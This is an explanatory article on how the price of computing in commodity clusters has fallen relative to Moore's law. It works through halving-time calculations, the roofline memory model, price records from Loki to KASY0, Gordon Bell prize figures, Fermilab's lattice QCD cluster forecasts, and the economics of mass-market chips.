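# Computing per dollar in commodity clusters: Moore's law, memory bandwidth and the price of brain-scale hardware

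## Computing per dollar, Moore's law and commodity clusters

A commodity cluster is a parallel computer built from mass-market computers or processors joined by a network, called the interconnect. Researchers have built them since the first Beowulf of 1994, which used ordinary PCs running the free Linux operating system. According to the Computer History Museum's *Broadening the Supercomputer Market*, such machines often equaled expensive custom systems at a fraction of the price. Can their price per unit of computing keep falling faster than Moore's law, the doubling of transistors per chip about every two years? And when does memory, which has improved more slowly than arithmetic, prevent this?

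AI forecasters were interested in the price trend of computing because, if a thinking machine needs roughly as much processing as a human brain, they could use the trend to estimate when somebody could afford one. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom fitted price trends in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation (running a copy of a brain in software). *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, compared their fits with three other sets of estimates.

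Researchers have disagreed about what counts as a cluster. Bell and Gray (2001), in *High Performance Computing*, applied the word to nearly every parallel machine of the day. Dongarra, Sterling and colleagues (2003), in *High Performance Computing Clusters, Constellations, MPPs, and Future Directions*, objected that this discarded the useful part of the idea. On their narrower definition, each node of a commodity cluster is a computer that its maker sells for standalone use, and the network is also an ordinary commercial product. A Beowulf is the special case in which both hardware and software come from the mass market, with little or no dependence on any one vendor. The narrower definition matters economically because nobody has to develop hardware for the cluster, so the buyer pays for parts, installation and wiring. The research group Epoch AI notes that Google only recently began selling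 its in-house AI chips to outside customers, so a hall full of them is a cluster in Bell and Gray's sense but fails the stricter test.

### Three claims under one name

Moore's law began as a claim about the number of components on a chip and their cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) observed that the cost per component falls as more components share one piece of silicon and one package, until defects ruin so many chips that the cost rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per circuit. That number had been doubling every year, and Moore extrapolated it to 65,000 by 1975.

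Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) divided the growth in components per chip into three factors. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32. He attributed the remaining factor of roughly 100 to cleverer circuits and devices that wasted less of the surface. These improvements were nearly exhausted, so he expected the doubling to slow to once every two years by the end of the decade. Strictly, Moore's law covers only the number of components per chip.

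In the popular version of Moore's law, processor performance doubles every 18 months. Moore disowned this version in a 1997 interview with Scientific American, *Gordon E. Moore*, saying, "I never said 18 months." In a later interview with Engineer Live, he said Dave House, a colleague at Intel, probably deserved the credit. "The 18-month rule" is a safer name for it. Extra transistors make a processor faster only if designers turn them into arithmetic units and keep those units supplied with data.

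Computing per dollar, or price-performance, is a third quantity, and the one that matters to anyone buying a cluster. It depends on the transistor count, but also on the factory's charges, the seller's margin and the cost of the rest of the machine. The analyst Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, argues that cost per transistor nearly stopped falling years ago, even as engineers kept packing in more transistors, and that it is now rising in the newest generations of chip manufacturing.

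The speed of the largest supercomputers is a poor measure of computing per dollar. Barkai (2023) calculates in *Unmatched* that peak supercomputer speed has grown about a thousandfold every 12 years since the 1980s, whereas doubling every two years would give a 64-fold increase over 12 years. He credits better processor design, accelerators, faster networks and the use of more processors together. Nobody has divided those speeds by the price of the machines, and a buyer can always get a faster computer by paying for a bigger one.

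Over six years, computing per dollar grows by a factor of 8 if it doubles every 24 months and by a factor of 16 if it doubles every 18 months. A forecaster who needs hardware to become a thousand times cheaper (about ten doublings) waits 20 years on the slower schedule and 15 on the faster one. A few years of data may not be enough to distinguish the two. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of AI-chip performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023, a doubling every 1.7 years, but the 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years includes both schedules.

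### Halving times

Price records are easier to compare as halving times: the time in which the price of a fixed amount of computing falls by half. Two dated prices are enough to calculate one. If a unit of computing costs P₀ at first and P₁ after t years, then

halving time = t × ln 2 ÷ ln(P₀ ÷ P₁)

Suppose the price falls from $10,000 to $1,000 in four years. The halving time is then 4 × 0.693 ÷ 2.303 = 1.2 years, or a little over 14 months. AI Impacts estimated the same rate, a tenfold gain every four years, for the quarter century before 2015 as a whole, but found much slower progress at the end of that period.

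An estimate based on only two prices can change a lot if one of them is wrong. If the later machine in the example really cost $1,500, the halving time becomes 17.5 months, and the trend roughly matches the 18-month rule, where before it looked clearly faster.

The choice of performance measure matters as much. Sandberg and Bostrom found, from the same historical dataset, that instructions per second per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years and floating-point operations per second per dollar every 7.7 years. The corresponding price halving times are 1.7 and 2.3 years. Inflation has a smaller effect. Epoch AI's growth rate of 49% a year is in constant dollars, and the same data in ordinary dollars give 45%, which lengthens the doubling time from 1.7 years to about 1.9.

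It also matters what the price includes. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts the purchase price of a graphics processor (GPU) and leaves out electricity, cooling and infrastructure. Epoch AI prices the accelerator card or module without the server around it. Both are reasonable ways to track chips, but such a series can show the price of computing falling steeply while the memory, network and power costs of a complete cluster barely change.

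### Peak, sustained and precision

The term "computing" in "computing per dollar" is just as ambiguous. The usual unit is the FLOP/s, one floating-point operation (such as an addition or multiplication) per second. Peak performance is the rate the hardware would reach if every arithmetic unit were always busy. TOP500 (2026), which ranks the world's fastest computers twice a year, calculates it from the processor's advertised clock rate. Sustained performance is the rate a real program achieves.

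A machine's sustained speed can be far below its peak. LineShine, a Chinese machine that took first place in the TOP500 ranking in June 2026, has a 64-bit peak of 2.736 exaflop/s, or 2.736 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that it sustained 2.198 exaflop/s, about 80% of peak, on Linpack, the benchmark used for the ranking, which solves a large dense system of linear equations. On HPCG, a benchmark where most of the entries in the equations are zero, TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists the machine at 22.00 petaflop/s, or 0.8% of peak. That is still the best HPCG result in the world. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives the same two scores for the November list.

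Price per peak FLOP/s can be misleading when comparing different kinds of machine. Bell and Gray estimated that clusters typically sustained 5–15% of their peak rate, while shared-memory computers, in which all processors use one common memory, sustained 30–50%. These ranges came from private correspondence, so they are a rule of thumb. At the midpoints of 10% and 40%, a cluster had to cost a quarter as much per peak FLOP/s as a shared-memory computer to match its price per sustained FLOP/s.

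Precision is the number of bits in which the hardware stores each number. Scientific programs traditionally use 64 bits, while AI programs often use 16, 8 or even 4, and chips process shorter numbers faster. El Capitan, the American machine in second place, does 1.809 exaflop/s on ordinary Linpack and 16.7 exaflop/s on a variant that mixes in lower precision, according to *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (Открытые системы, 2026). Comparing these two figures directly would suggest a ninefold improvement, even though the computer is the same. To correct for precision, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long does not raise the score.

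### Memory and the roofline rule

The same hardware can reach 80% of its peak performance on one program and under 1% on another, usually largely because of main memory. Memory has three separate properties. Capacity is how many bytes it holds, latency is the delay between requesting data and receiving it, and bandwidth is how many bytes per second can move between memory and the processor.

The longer the memory latency, the more requests a processor must keep in flight to use its full bandwidth. In *Memory Bandwidth and System Balance in HPC Systems*, McCalpin (2021) gives the example of a server processor from about 2005 with a latency of 60 nanoseconds and a bandwidth of 6.4 gigabytes per second. Multiplying the two gives 384 bytes, or six 64-byte blocks. To use the full bandwidth, the processor must therefore keep six requests in flight at all times, launching each at least 60 nanoseconds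 before it needs the data. Enough simultaneous requests can hide the latency, but they cannot raise the connection's maximum bandwidth.

Machine balance measures how well a computer's memory keeps up with its arithmetic. It is memory bandwidth divided by peak arithmetic rate, in bytes per FLOP. Some authors invert the ratio. In *A Survey of Memory Bandwidth and Machine Balance*, McCalpin divides peak operations by sustained memory accesses, so a higher number means that memory is slower relative to arithmetic. He used measured memory rates because advertised rates exclude delays that occur in real programs. The corresponding property of a program is its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs per byte it moves to or from memory. Adding two long lists of 64-bit numbers has a very low intensity because each addition moves 24 bytes, reading two numbers and writing one. Multiplying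 two large matrices has a high intensity because the processor can use each number many times while it is in the cache, a small, fast memory on the chip.

Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, combined these quantities into one rule:

attainable rate = the smaller of (peak rate) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

They chose the term "operational intensity" partly because earlier authors had based "arithmetic intensity" on traffic between processor and cache, whereas the rule depends on the traffic that reaches main memory. The attainable rate, plotted against intensity on logarithmic scales, rises along a slope and then goes flat, like a roof. A program on the slope is memory-bound, so faster arithmetic would not speed it up, while a program on the flat part is compute-bound. The two parts meet at the ridge point, where intensity equals peak rate divided by bandwidth.

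A hypothetical machine has a 64-bit peak of 100 gigaflop/s (10¹¹ operations per second), a memory bandwidth of 20 gigabytes per second and a price of $1,000. Its balance is 0.2 bytes per FLOP and its ridge point is 5 FLOP per byte. A hypothetical successor has twice the peak, with the same memory and price.

| Arithmetic intensity (FLOP per byte) | Bandwidth × intensity (gigaflop/s) | Attainable, peak of 100 (gigaflop/s) | Attainable, peak of 200 (gigaflop/s) |
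|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 400 | 100 | 200 |

The price per peak gigaflop/s has halved, from $10 on the old machine to $5 on the new one. The price per sustained gigaflop/s has also halved for the program in the bottom row, but for the program in the top row it is $100 on both machines.

Something very close to this happened with two AMD server processors that Williams and colleagues compared. The Opteron X4 had slightly more than four times the peak of the Opteron X2, but it used the same socket and so the same memory channels. The ridge point moved from 1.0 to 4.4 FLOP per byte. The four scientific kernels (small core routines) in their study had intensities between 0.17 and 1.64, so all four were memory-bound on the newer chip. Multiplication by a sparse matrix, which consists mostly of zeros, had the lowest intensity, at 0.17 to 0.25. HPCG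 relies heavily on that operation, while the intensity of dense matrix work rises with the size of the problem. This probably explains most of the hundredfold gap between LineShine's two scores, although time spent waiting on the network likely contributes.

The rule only sets an upper limit, and poorly optimized code falls well short of it. On the Opteron X2, bandwidth dropped from 15 gigabytes per second to 11 without software prefetching (requesting data before it is needed), and to 4.8 when programmers also failed to keep data in the memory attached to the processor using it.

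Machine balance has also worsened. McCalpin estimates that peak FLOP/s per processor socket grew by 50–60% a year and memory bandwidth by about 23%. At those rates the ridge point doubles roughly every three years. After six years, or two doublings, a program that could just reach peak speed on the old machine would reach only about a quarter of peak on a new one.

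## The price record of PC clusters, 1994 to 2003

NASA started the Beowulf project to get a one-gigaflop/s workstation for less than $50,000. Bader (2026), in *Linux and High-Performance Computing*, takes this from the recollections of James Fischer, who managed the NASA program behind the project. The target comes to $50 per megaflop/s, though Fischer's phrase doesn't specify the precision or whether the speed was peak or sustained. (A dollar per megaflop/s is the same as $1,000 per gigaflop/s, and cluster builders quoted both.) The prototype cost about $40,000, roughly the price of a high-end workstation at the time. According to Bader, NASA had found that disk capacity and bandwidth mattered far more than arithmetic speed to how long its scientists waited for a response.

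### From Loki to KASY0

A group at Los Alamos National Laboratory built Loki in September 1996 from 16 PCs with 200 MHz Pentium Pro processors. *The Space Simulator* (Warren, Fryer and Goda, 2003) itemizes its parts, which cost $51,379 in total. Loki's peak speed was 3.2 gigaflop/s, or $16 per megaflop/s. It sustained 1.28 gigaflop/s on the group's own N-body code, which simulates the motion of many bodies under their mutual gravity. That came to $40 per megaflop/s, below NASA's target price. At the Supercomputing conference that year, the group also ran the code on Loki and a second 16-processor cluster, Hyglac, together. The combined system reached 2.19 gigaflop/s, about 15% less per processor than Loki alone.

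The group's next cluster, Avalon, used faster DEC Alpha processors. Warren, Hagberg and colleagues report in *Avalon* that the first 70 nodes cost $152,175 in April 1998. Five days after the nodes arrived, the machine ran Linpack at 19.3 gigaflop/s. The group doubled Avalon to 140 nodes in September, raising the total price to $313,082. By mid-October it had reached 48.6 gigaflop/s, or about $6,400 per gigaflop/s. Avalon was the first Linux cluster to make the TOP500 list.

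Avalon's price per megaflop/s also varied widely with the measure of speed used. The original 70 nodes cost $2 per megaflop/s at peak speed and $8 on Linpack. A two-week simulation of shock waves in a solid averaged 9.4 gigaflop/s, or $16 per megaflop/s, and a 26-hour galaxy-formation run averaged 6.78 gigaflop/s, or $22 per megaflop/s. The highest of these four prices is 11 times the lowest, although all are for the same hardware in the same spring.

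The next machine in the record was KLAT2, a cluster of 64 PCs with 700 MHz AMD Athlon processors. In May, the University of Kentucky (2000) announced that it had broken the $1,000 per gigaflop/s barrier. AMD donated the processors, but the university rightly counted them at their retail value of about $13,000. The network cost just over $8,000 and everything else about $20,000, including pizza and soda for the student volunteers. KLAT2 exceeded 64 gigaflop/s on a Linpack-style problem of 40,960 equations, so at a total of $41,000 it cost about $640 per gigaflop/s.

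But that result was in 32-bit arithmetic, which the Athlon could process at twice the peak speed of 64-bit arithmetic. At the 64-bit precision scientists normally used, KLAT2 reached 22.8 gigaflop/s with an untuned version of the program, according to *Frequently Asked Questions about KLAT2*, a page by The Aggregate, the research group that built it. That raises the price to about $1,800 per gigaflop/s. The TOP500 list did not accept the 32-bit score, and The Aggregate's *KLAT2's ScaLAPACK Numbers* says the builders would have chosen a different configuration had they known this.

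The Los Alamos group claimed much the same milestone more than two years later with its Space Simulator, a cluster of 294 small Shuttle PCs with 2.53 GHz Pentium 4 processors that cost $483,855 in September 2002. In October it ran 64-bit Linpack at 665.1 gigaflop/s, and Warren and colleagues believed it was the first machine on the TOP500 list to cost less than a dollar per megaflop/s. In April 2003 they ran the benchmark again with newer mathematical and message-passing software and got 757.1 gigaflop/s, which lowered the price from 73 cents per megaflop/s to 64 without any change to the processors.

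In August 2003 the University of Kentucky (2003) announced that its KASY0 cluster had broken another price barrier, $100 per gigaflop/s. KASY0 had 128 working nodes and four spares, and cost $39,454. The record was again set in 32-bit arithmetic, at 471.5 gigaflop/s, or $84 per gigaflop/s. Further tuning lowered this to $82 in September. In 64-bit arithmetic the machine sustained 187.3 gigaflop/s, or $211 per gigaflop/s.

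The prices below are for 64-bit results on Linpack or an equivalent dense system of equations. KASY0's peak is calculated from the university's statement that 187.3 gigaflop/s was just over 35% of peak.

| Machine | Date of result | Price | 64-bit peak (gigaflop/s) | Linpack (gigaflop/s) | $ per peak gigaflop/s | $ per Linpack gigaflop/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avalon, 70 nodes | April 1998 | $152,175 | 75 | 19.3 | 2,040 | 7,880 |
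| Avalon, 140 nodes | October 1998 | $313,082 | 149 | 48.6 | 2,100 | 6,440 |
| KLAT2 | May 2000 | about $41,000 | 89 | 22.8 | 460 | 1,800 |
| Space Simulator | October 2002 | $483,855 | 1,488 | 665.1 | 325 | 727 |
| Space Simulator, new software | April 2003 | $483,855 | 1,488 | 757.1 | 325 | 639 |
| KASY0 | August 2003 | $39,454 | about 530 | 187.3 | about 74 | 211 |

From the full Avalon to the Space Simulator's first result, the Linpack price halved every 15 months. With KASY0 as the endpoint instead, the halving time is 12 months. Chips did not become three times cheaper in the less than a year between the Space Simulator and KASY0, but the Kentucky group had designed an unusually cheap network for KASY0. Volunteers also assembled the machine, though this made little difference to the price, since assembly and an extended warranty came to only about 2% of the Space Simulator's bill. The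 fairest comparison is probably between KLAT2 and KASY0, since the same university built each for about $40,000 and tuned both for 32-bit arithmetic. Between them, the 32-bit price halved every 13 months.

None of these prices includes the cost of running the machine. For Avalon, Warren and colleagues estimated $15,000 a year for electricity and $6,000 for floor space. They calculated that if Avalon's value followed the 18-month rule, after about six years the machine would be worth less than the annual cost of its power and space.

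### The Gordon Bell prizes

Linpack is only one program, and most computers perform better on it than on most others. The Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for parallel computing, had a price-performance category in which teams competed on scientific problems of their own choosing. Its rules excluded "stunt" machines, such as a pair of used Z-80 processors bought for a dollar. *A look back on 30 years of the Gordon Bell Prize*, by Bell, Bailey and colleagues, lists the winners' results, mostly in gigaflop/s per million dollars. The table converts these into dollars per megaflop/s.

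| Year | Winning system | $ per sustained megaflop/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Connection Machine CM-2 | 2,500 |
| 1990 | Intel iPSC/860, 128 nodes | 1,250 |
| 1992 | Mixed collection of networked machines | 1,000 |
| 1993 | SNAP, custom-built | 154 |
| 1994 | 8 HP workstations | 333 |
| 1995 | 20 HP workstations | 278 |
| 1996 | SGI Power Challenge, 6 processors | 159 |
| 1997 | 28 DEC Alpha machines | 93 |
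| 1997 | 16 Pentium Pro PCs | 56 |
| 1998 | Custom machine for particle physics, 32-bit | 12.5 |
| 1998, second prize | Avalon, 70 nodes | 15.4 |
| 1999 | GRAPE-5, custom-built for gravity | 6.9 |
| 2000 | Pentium III cluster | 0.92 |
| 2001 | Low-cost cluster | 0.25 |

Between 1992 and 2001 the winning price fell by a factor of about 4,000, or by half every nine months. No component in a PC became cheaper that quickly for that long, except perhaps the hard disk. The prizes are good evidence that useful work on clusters became very cheap, but they are a poor measure of how fast, because the series mixes custom machines with clusters, and the precision and application change from year to year. The 2000 winner trained a neural network, which is mostly dense matrix arithmetic and suits a cheap processor with modest memory. Its price per megaflop/s was 17 times lower than Avalon's two years earlier,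 whereas the 64-bit Linpack price fell only 3.6-fold between Avalon and KLAT2. Entrants also chose their own problems, so winning depended partly on how well they matched a program to a cheap machine.

The price-performance awards also stopped. Bell and colleagues write that they ran through 2002, but their own list has no winner in that category for that year. A new Linpack price record did not appear until April 2005. In *New Dollars per GFLOPS Record* (2005), a message to the Beowulf mailing list, Tim Mattox, who had been the main architect of KASY0, expressed surprise that it had taken so long. He guessed that chipmakers' trouble with a new generation of manufacturing had slowed the arrival of faster, cheaper processors.

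### Loki against the Space Simulator

A direct test of whether clusters outran Moore's law needs two machines with known prices, running the same programs. Loki and the Space Simulator come closest. The same group built both, and their price lists date from September 1996 and September 2002. Warren and colleagues used Moore's law as their benchmark, taking it to mean a doubling every 18 months, or a factor of 16 over those six years.

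The following gains come from their price lists and benchmark scores. The NAS benchmarks are small parallel programs from NASA, meant to approximate the performance an ordinary user can expect. BT, SP and LU imitate the core of a fluid-flow simulation, and MG solves equations on a series of coarser and finer grids. The group ran all four on 16 processors of each machine, and the price used here is 16 times the machine's average cost per node.

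| Quantity | Loki, 1996 | Space Simulator, 2002 | Gain per dollar | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk capacity | $111 per gigabyte | $1.04 per gigabyte | 107 | 10.7 |
| Peak arithmetic | $16.06 per megaflop/s | $0.33 per megaflop/s | 49 | 12.8 |
| DRAM capacity | $7.34 per megabyte | $0.23 per megabyte | 32 | 14.4 |
| NAS LU | $120 per megaflop/s | $3.97 per megaflop/s | 30 | 14.6 |
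| NAS MG | $174 per megaflop/s | $5.74 per megaflop/s | 30 | 14.6 |
| NAS BT | $145 per megaflop/s | $5.88 per megaflop/s | 25 | 15.6 |
| NAS SP | $201 per megaflop/s | $10.29 per megaflop/s | 20 | 16.8 |
| N-body code | $40.14 per megaflop/s | $2.69 per megaflop/s | 15 | 18.5 |

Two of these figures differ from those in the paper's text. Warren and colleagues round the later disk price to "close to $1" a gigabyte, which makes the gain about 111-fold. They also write that BT beat the 18-month rule by 25%, but their own scores give a margin of 54% for BT and 22% for SP. Using their rounded price per node, half of Loki's, raises SP's margin to exactly 25%, so they probably reported the SP result as BT's.

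The gains were smaller on measures closer to the work the group bought the machine for. Disk space per dollar improved nearly seven times as much as the 18-month rule predicts. Peak arithmetic per dollar rose 49-fold, about three times the prediction, but performance per dollar on the group's N-body code rose only 15-fold, slightly less than predicted. Nearly all the difference between those two gains arose because Loki had sustained 40% of its peak on that code and the Space Simulator sustained 12%.

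Software caused some of the loss. Much of the Pentium 4's peak speed came from SSE instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once, but ordinary compiled code often left them unused. In a test of just the gravity calculation, a compiler that used them raised the speed of the Space Simulator's processor from 793 to 1,357 megaflop/s. The group hoped to double the speed of the whole N-body code by rewriting its innermost loop by hand. If that had worked, the gain would have been about 30, in line with the better NAS results. Memory bandwidth limited several of the NAS benchmarks, and such rewriting could not have raised it.

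The starting price is also less certain than Loki's itemized bill suggests. A timeline in the earlier Avalon paper by Warren and colleagues gives the cost as $63,000, without a breakdown. At that price the N-body gain is 18 instead of 15, which moves the code from just behind the 18-month rule to just ahead of it. According to the same timeline, the parts for a second Loki would have cost less than $25,000 by August 1997, 11 months after the purchase, so a comparison beginning then would have started from a much lower price.

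Avalon provides a check on the N-body trend from the middle of the period. Between Loki and the first 70 nodes of Avalon, 19 months apart, the price of the group's prize-winning galaxy simulation fell by a factor of 2.6, a halving time of about 14 months. On the group's standard N-body test problem, the price fell by a factor of only about 2.3 in the two years between Loki and the full Avalon of September 1998, a halving time of 20 months. Both comparisons use the same two clusters and essentially the same code. Because their halving times differ so much, the N-body result of 18.5 months roughly matches the 18-month rule but is too uncertain to show whether prices fell faster or slower than the rule predicts.

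The choice of doubling time matters at least as much. Moore's two-year doubling predicts only a factor of 8, and every row of the table exceeds that. Peak arithmetic improved 3 times as much as the popular version of the law predicts and 6 times as much as the two-year version predicts. For the N-body code, those ratios are 0.9 and 1.9. A claim that clusters beat Moore's law by some factor therefore has to specify both the quantity and the version of the law.

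### Fermilab's lattice clusters

Two machines make only one interval. The American particle-physics laboratory Fermilab kept a longer series, for programs that compute the behavior of the strong nuclear force on a grid of points in space and time (lattice quantum chromodynamics, or lattice QCD). Fermilab's *Cluster Price/Performance Trends* gives prices per sustained megaflop/s in 32-bit arithmetic, with the network included:

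| Date | Cluster | Megaflop/s per node | Cost per node | $ per megaflop/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1998 | 32 nodes, 350 MHz Pentium II | 50 | $2,000 | 40 |
| July 1999 | 64 nodes, 450 MHz Pentium II | 63 | $2,200 | 35 |
| July 1999 | 8 nodes, 400 MHz Pentium II, faster network | 77 | $4,170 | 54 |
| November 2000 | 80 nodes, 700 MHz Pentium III | 185 | $2,800 | 15.1 |
| October 2002 | 128 nodes, 2.4 GHz Xeon | 780 | $3,200 | 4.1 |

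The price fell 9.8-fold between the first and last entries in the series, a span of just under four years, which gives a halving time of 1.2 years. In 2004 Don Holmgren of Fermilab fitted a line through the series and got a halving time of 1.25 years, as he reports in *PC Clusters for Lattice QCD*. Over the same period, the price would have fallen by a factor of about 6 under the 18-month rule and about 4 under Moore's two-year doubling.

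Part of the clusters' apparent gain came from the programs. The first two clusters belonged to other institutions, and *Comparing Clusters and Supercomputers for Lattice QCD*, which covers the earliest of them, notes that its PC benchmarks used no assembly code. By 2000 Fermilab was running a different version of the physics code, with hand-written SSE routines for its most common operation. *Lattice QCD on PCs?* shows how much difference good tuning could make. In 2001 it put the cost of a commercial PC cluster at $3–4 per sustained 32-bit megaflop/s, and Fermilab's cluster of October 2002 was still just above that range, at $4.1.

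The 2002 figure looks optimistic, because the 780 megaflop/s in the price series is almost certainly the speed of a node working alone. On the same page, Fermilab reports that one node of that cluster sustained 783 megaflop/s alone, and that each node sustained 588 when all 128 worked together. Using 588 raises the price to $5.4 per megaflop/s and the halving time to 1.36 years, or a little over 16 months, which is still slightly ahead of the 18-month rule.

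Fermilab also published forecasts, which makes its series unusually useful for judging how far such a trend can be extended. Holmgren based the forecasts on chip makers' published plans but, as a precaution, assumed several technologies would arrive a year late. He expected 4 GHz Pentium 4 processors in 2005 and the equivalent of 5 GHz in 2006. He also expected faster memory connections and thought network cost would fall from about $1,000 per node to $500.

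The forecasts were for a program called asqtad, and the first three purchases in the table are rated on the same program.

| Forecast date | Forecast ($ per megaflop/s) | Purchase | Price achieved ($ per megaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 1.58–1.64 | 2.8 GHz Pentium 4 cluster, mid-2004 | 1.64–2.00 |
| Late 2004 | 1.36 | 3.2 GHz Pentium 4 cluster, June 2005 | 1.45 |
| Late 2005 | 0.95 | Expansion of the same cluster, autumn 2005 | 1.18 |
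| Late 2006 | 0.47 | Kaon, October 2006 | 0.61 (average of two programs) |

The range for 2004 reflects measured speeds of 900 to 1,100 megaflop/s per node, with the reused network valued at its replacement cost. The 2005 prices come from *U.S. Lattice Clusters and the USQCD Project* (Holmgren, 2005). Processors with the faster memory connection Holmgren had counted on existed by then, but he judged them too expensive for lattice work. The expansion therefore used the same 3.2 GHz chips as before. It was cheaper only because processor and network prices had fallen, and it missed the forecast by 24%.

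Kaon, the 2006 cluster, used nodes with two dual-core 2 GHz AMD Opterons instead of the forecast 5 GHz Pentium. Each node was faster than forecast, at 4.26 gigaflop/s against 3.0, but cost $2,617 instead of the forecast $1,400. Holmgren (2011), in *LQCD-ext Technical Performance and Remaining Plans for FY10/FY11 Deployments*, gives the resulting price as $0.61 per megaflop/s, 30% above the forecast.

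The actual error was probably larger, because by then Fermilab rated its clusters on the average of asqtad and a second program that ran faster. On this average, the June 2005 cluster cost $1.15 per megaflop/s, compared with $1.45 for asqtad alone. If the ratio was the same for Kaon, its asqtad price was about $0.77, about 60% above the forecast. This is a modest error for a technology forecast, equivalent to a delay of about a year at the old rate. But all the purchases cost more than forecast, even though Holmgren had allowed for a year's delay in several technologies.

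The slowdown continued. By 2011, Holmgren's fit to Fermilab's newer clusters showed their price per unit of computing halving every 1.613 years, or a little over 19 months. This was slower than the 18-month rule but still faster than Moore's two-year doubling would imply.

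## Why mass-market parts were cheaper

In the early 2000s, Bell and Gray put proprietary supercomputers at up to $30,000 per microprocessor and commodity clusters at about $3,000 per slice (one processor with its share of the machine). Better circuits can't explain the price gap. According to the National Academies' *Brief History of Supercomputing*, custom machines had by then moved to CMOS, the same basic chip technology as PCs, and lost their lead in speed.

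The price gap was narrower for programs that clusters ran inefficiently. If a cluster's processors cost a tenth as much as a shared-memory machine's at equal peak speed, but the cluster sustains only a quarter as large a fraction of its peak, the saving per sustained FLOP/s is 2.5-fold rather than tenfold. The National Academies also put the advantage of commodity clusters at roughly tenfold, but only for programs that need little communication between processors.

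### Fixed costs and volume

The price of a chip is its unit cost plus the maker's margin:

price = (fixed cost ÷ units sold) + marginal cost + margin

The fixed cost includes designing the chip and equipping the factory, and it stays the same however many chips the company sells. The marginal cost is the silicon, packaging and testing for one more chip. The table below uses invented round numbers.

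| | Supercomputer chip | PC chip |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | $20 million | $2 billion |
| Units sold | 5,000 | 40 million |
| Fixed cost per chip | $4,000 | $50 |
| Marginal cost | $200 | $50 |
| Margin | $800 | $100 |
| Price | $5,000 | $200 |

The PC chip maker spends 100 times as much on development as the supercomputer company and keeps half the selling price as margin, but its chip is still 25 times cheaper. If the supercomputer company gave up its whole margin, the price of its chip would fall only to $4,200. If it instead sold ten times as many chips at the same margin, the price would fall to $1,400.

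In *Custom vs Commodity Processors*, the chip architect Bill Dally (2005) estimated that a custom scientific processor cost $5–10 million to develop, plus $100–200 for each copy. At the upper figures, each processor would cost $1,200 in a run of 10,000 and $300 in a run of 100,000. The Space Simulator needed only 294 processors, so a custom chip made for that machine alone would have cost about $34,000 per copy, while the Los Alamos group paid $254 for each Pentium 4.

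Dally nevertheless thought custom processors could win. His proposed chip, Merrimac, had a 64-bit peak of 128 gigaflop/s, compared with 6.4 for a Pentium 4 of similar size. If the Pentium cost $254, Merrimac would match its price per peak FLOP/s after a production run of about 2,000 chips, which a large national laboratory could buy. But Merrimac's performance figures came from simulation, and Dally acknowledged that little application software took advantage of such processors. He also noted that software usually costs much more than hardware, so the total cost could be high even if the custom chip was cheap.

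High volume also pays for better engineering. The National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005) explains that makers of commodity processors could afford to design circuits by hand for high clock rates. Custom processors used simpler design methods and reached about a quarter of the clock rate in comparable chip technology. They partly compensated with more memory bandwidth and more parallel arithmetic, as Merrimac would have.

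Factories are a much larger fixed cost than design. Deelman, Dongarra and colleagues (2025) put the price of an advanced chip factory at more than $10 billion, which only products with very high demand can justify. Scientific computing is too small a market to justify one, so since the mid-1990s it has relied on processors designed for other buyers. Contract manufacturers partly solve this problem for small customers. They pool orders from many chip designers to gain economies of scale, as *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) describes. Each designer still has to recover its own design costs.

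### Learning, competition and free software

Manufacturers also get better at making a product as they make more of it. Wright described this pattern in aircraft production in 1936. Wright's law relates the cost of a unit to z, the number of units produced so far:

cost = cost of the first unit × z^(−α)

The learning rate is the fraction by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) gives it as 1 − 2^(−α), where cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −α. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) found an average rate of 20% across seven generations of DRAM between 1974 and 1992. More recently, Goldberg and colleagues estimated a rate of about 22% for chip manufacturing. At a 20% rate, a tenfold increase in cumulative production lowers unit cost by 52%.

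Irwin and Klenow found that little of this learning carried over from one generation of chips to the next. The spillovers were weak, and marginally significant in two of the seven generations. A manufacturer therefore had to repeat much of the process with each new chip, which favored designs that sold in large numbers before they became obsolete. A run of 5,000 supercomputer chips might be too short for the manufacturer to learn to make them cheaply.

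Competition passed more of these savings on to buyers. Before buying the Space Simulator, Warren and colleagues compared Intel and AMD processors and found that Intel's ran their programs faster at similar prices. They also rejected a faster type of memory because it wasn't worth the extra cost. Owners of proprietary machines had fewer such choices. Bell writes in *A Brief History of Supercomputing* that each proprietary platform had low sales and huge sunk costs in software, and tied its users to one vendor.

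Nearly all the cost of software is fixed, because copying it costs almost nothing. A supercomputer company had to recover the cost of its own operating system and compilers from a few customers. The Space Simulator's builders used only freely available software for their first Linpack run, including the operating system, compiler and benchmark. They used Intel's compiler for part of the later, faster run. *Reinventing High Performance Computing* (Reed, Gannon and Dongarra, 2022) reports that TOP500 machines ran a variety of custom operating systems in 1993, whereas by 2022 all 500 ran Linux.

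### A lower price or a faster decline

These advantages explain why a cluster was cheaper than a custom machine of the same year. But switching to mass-market parts lowers the price level only once, so it doesn't by itself explain why cluster prices should keep falling faster than Moore's law.

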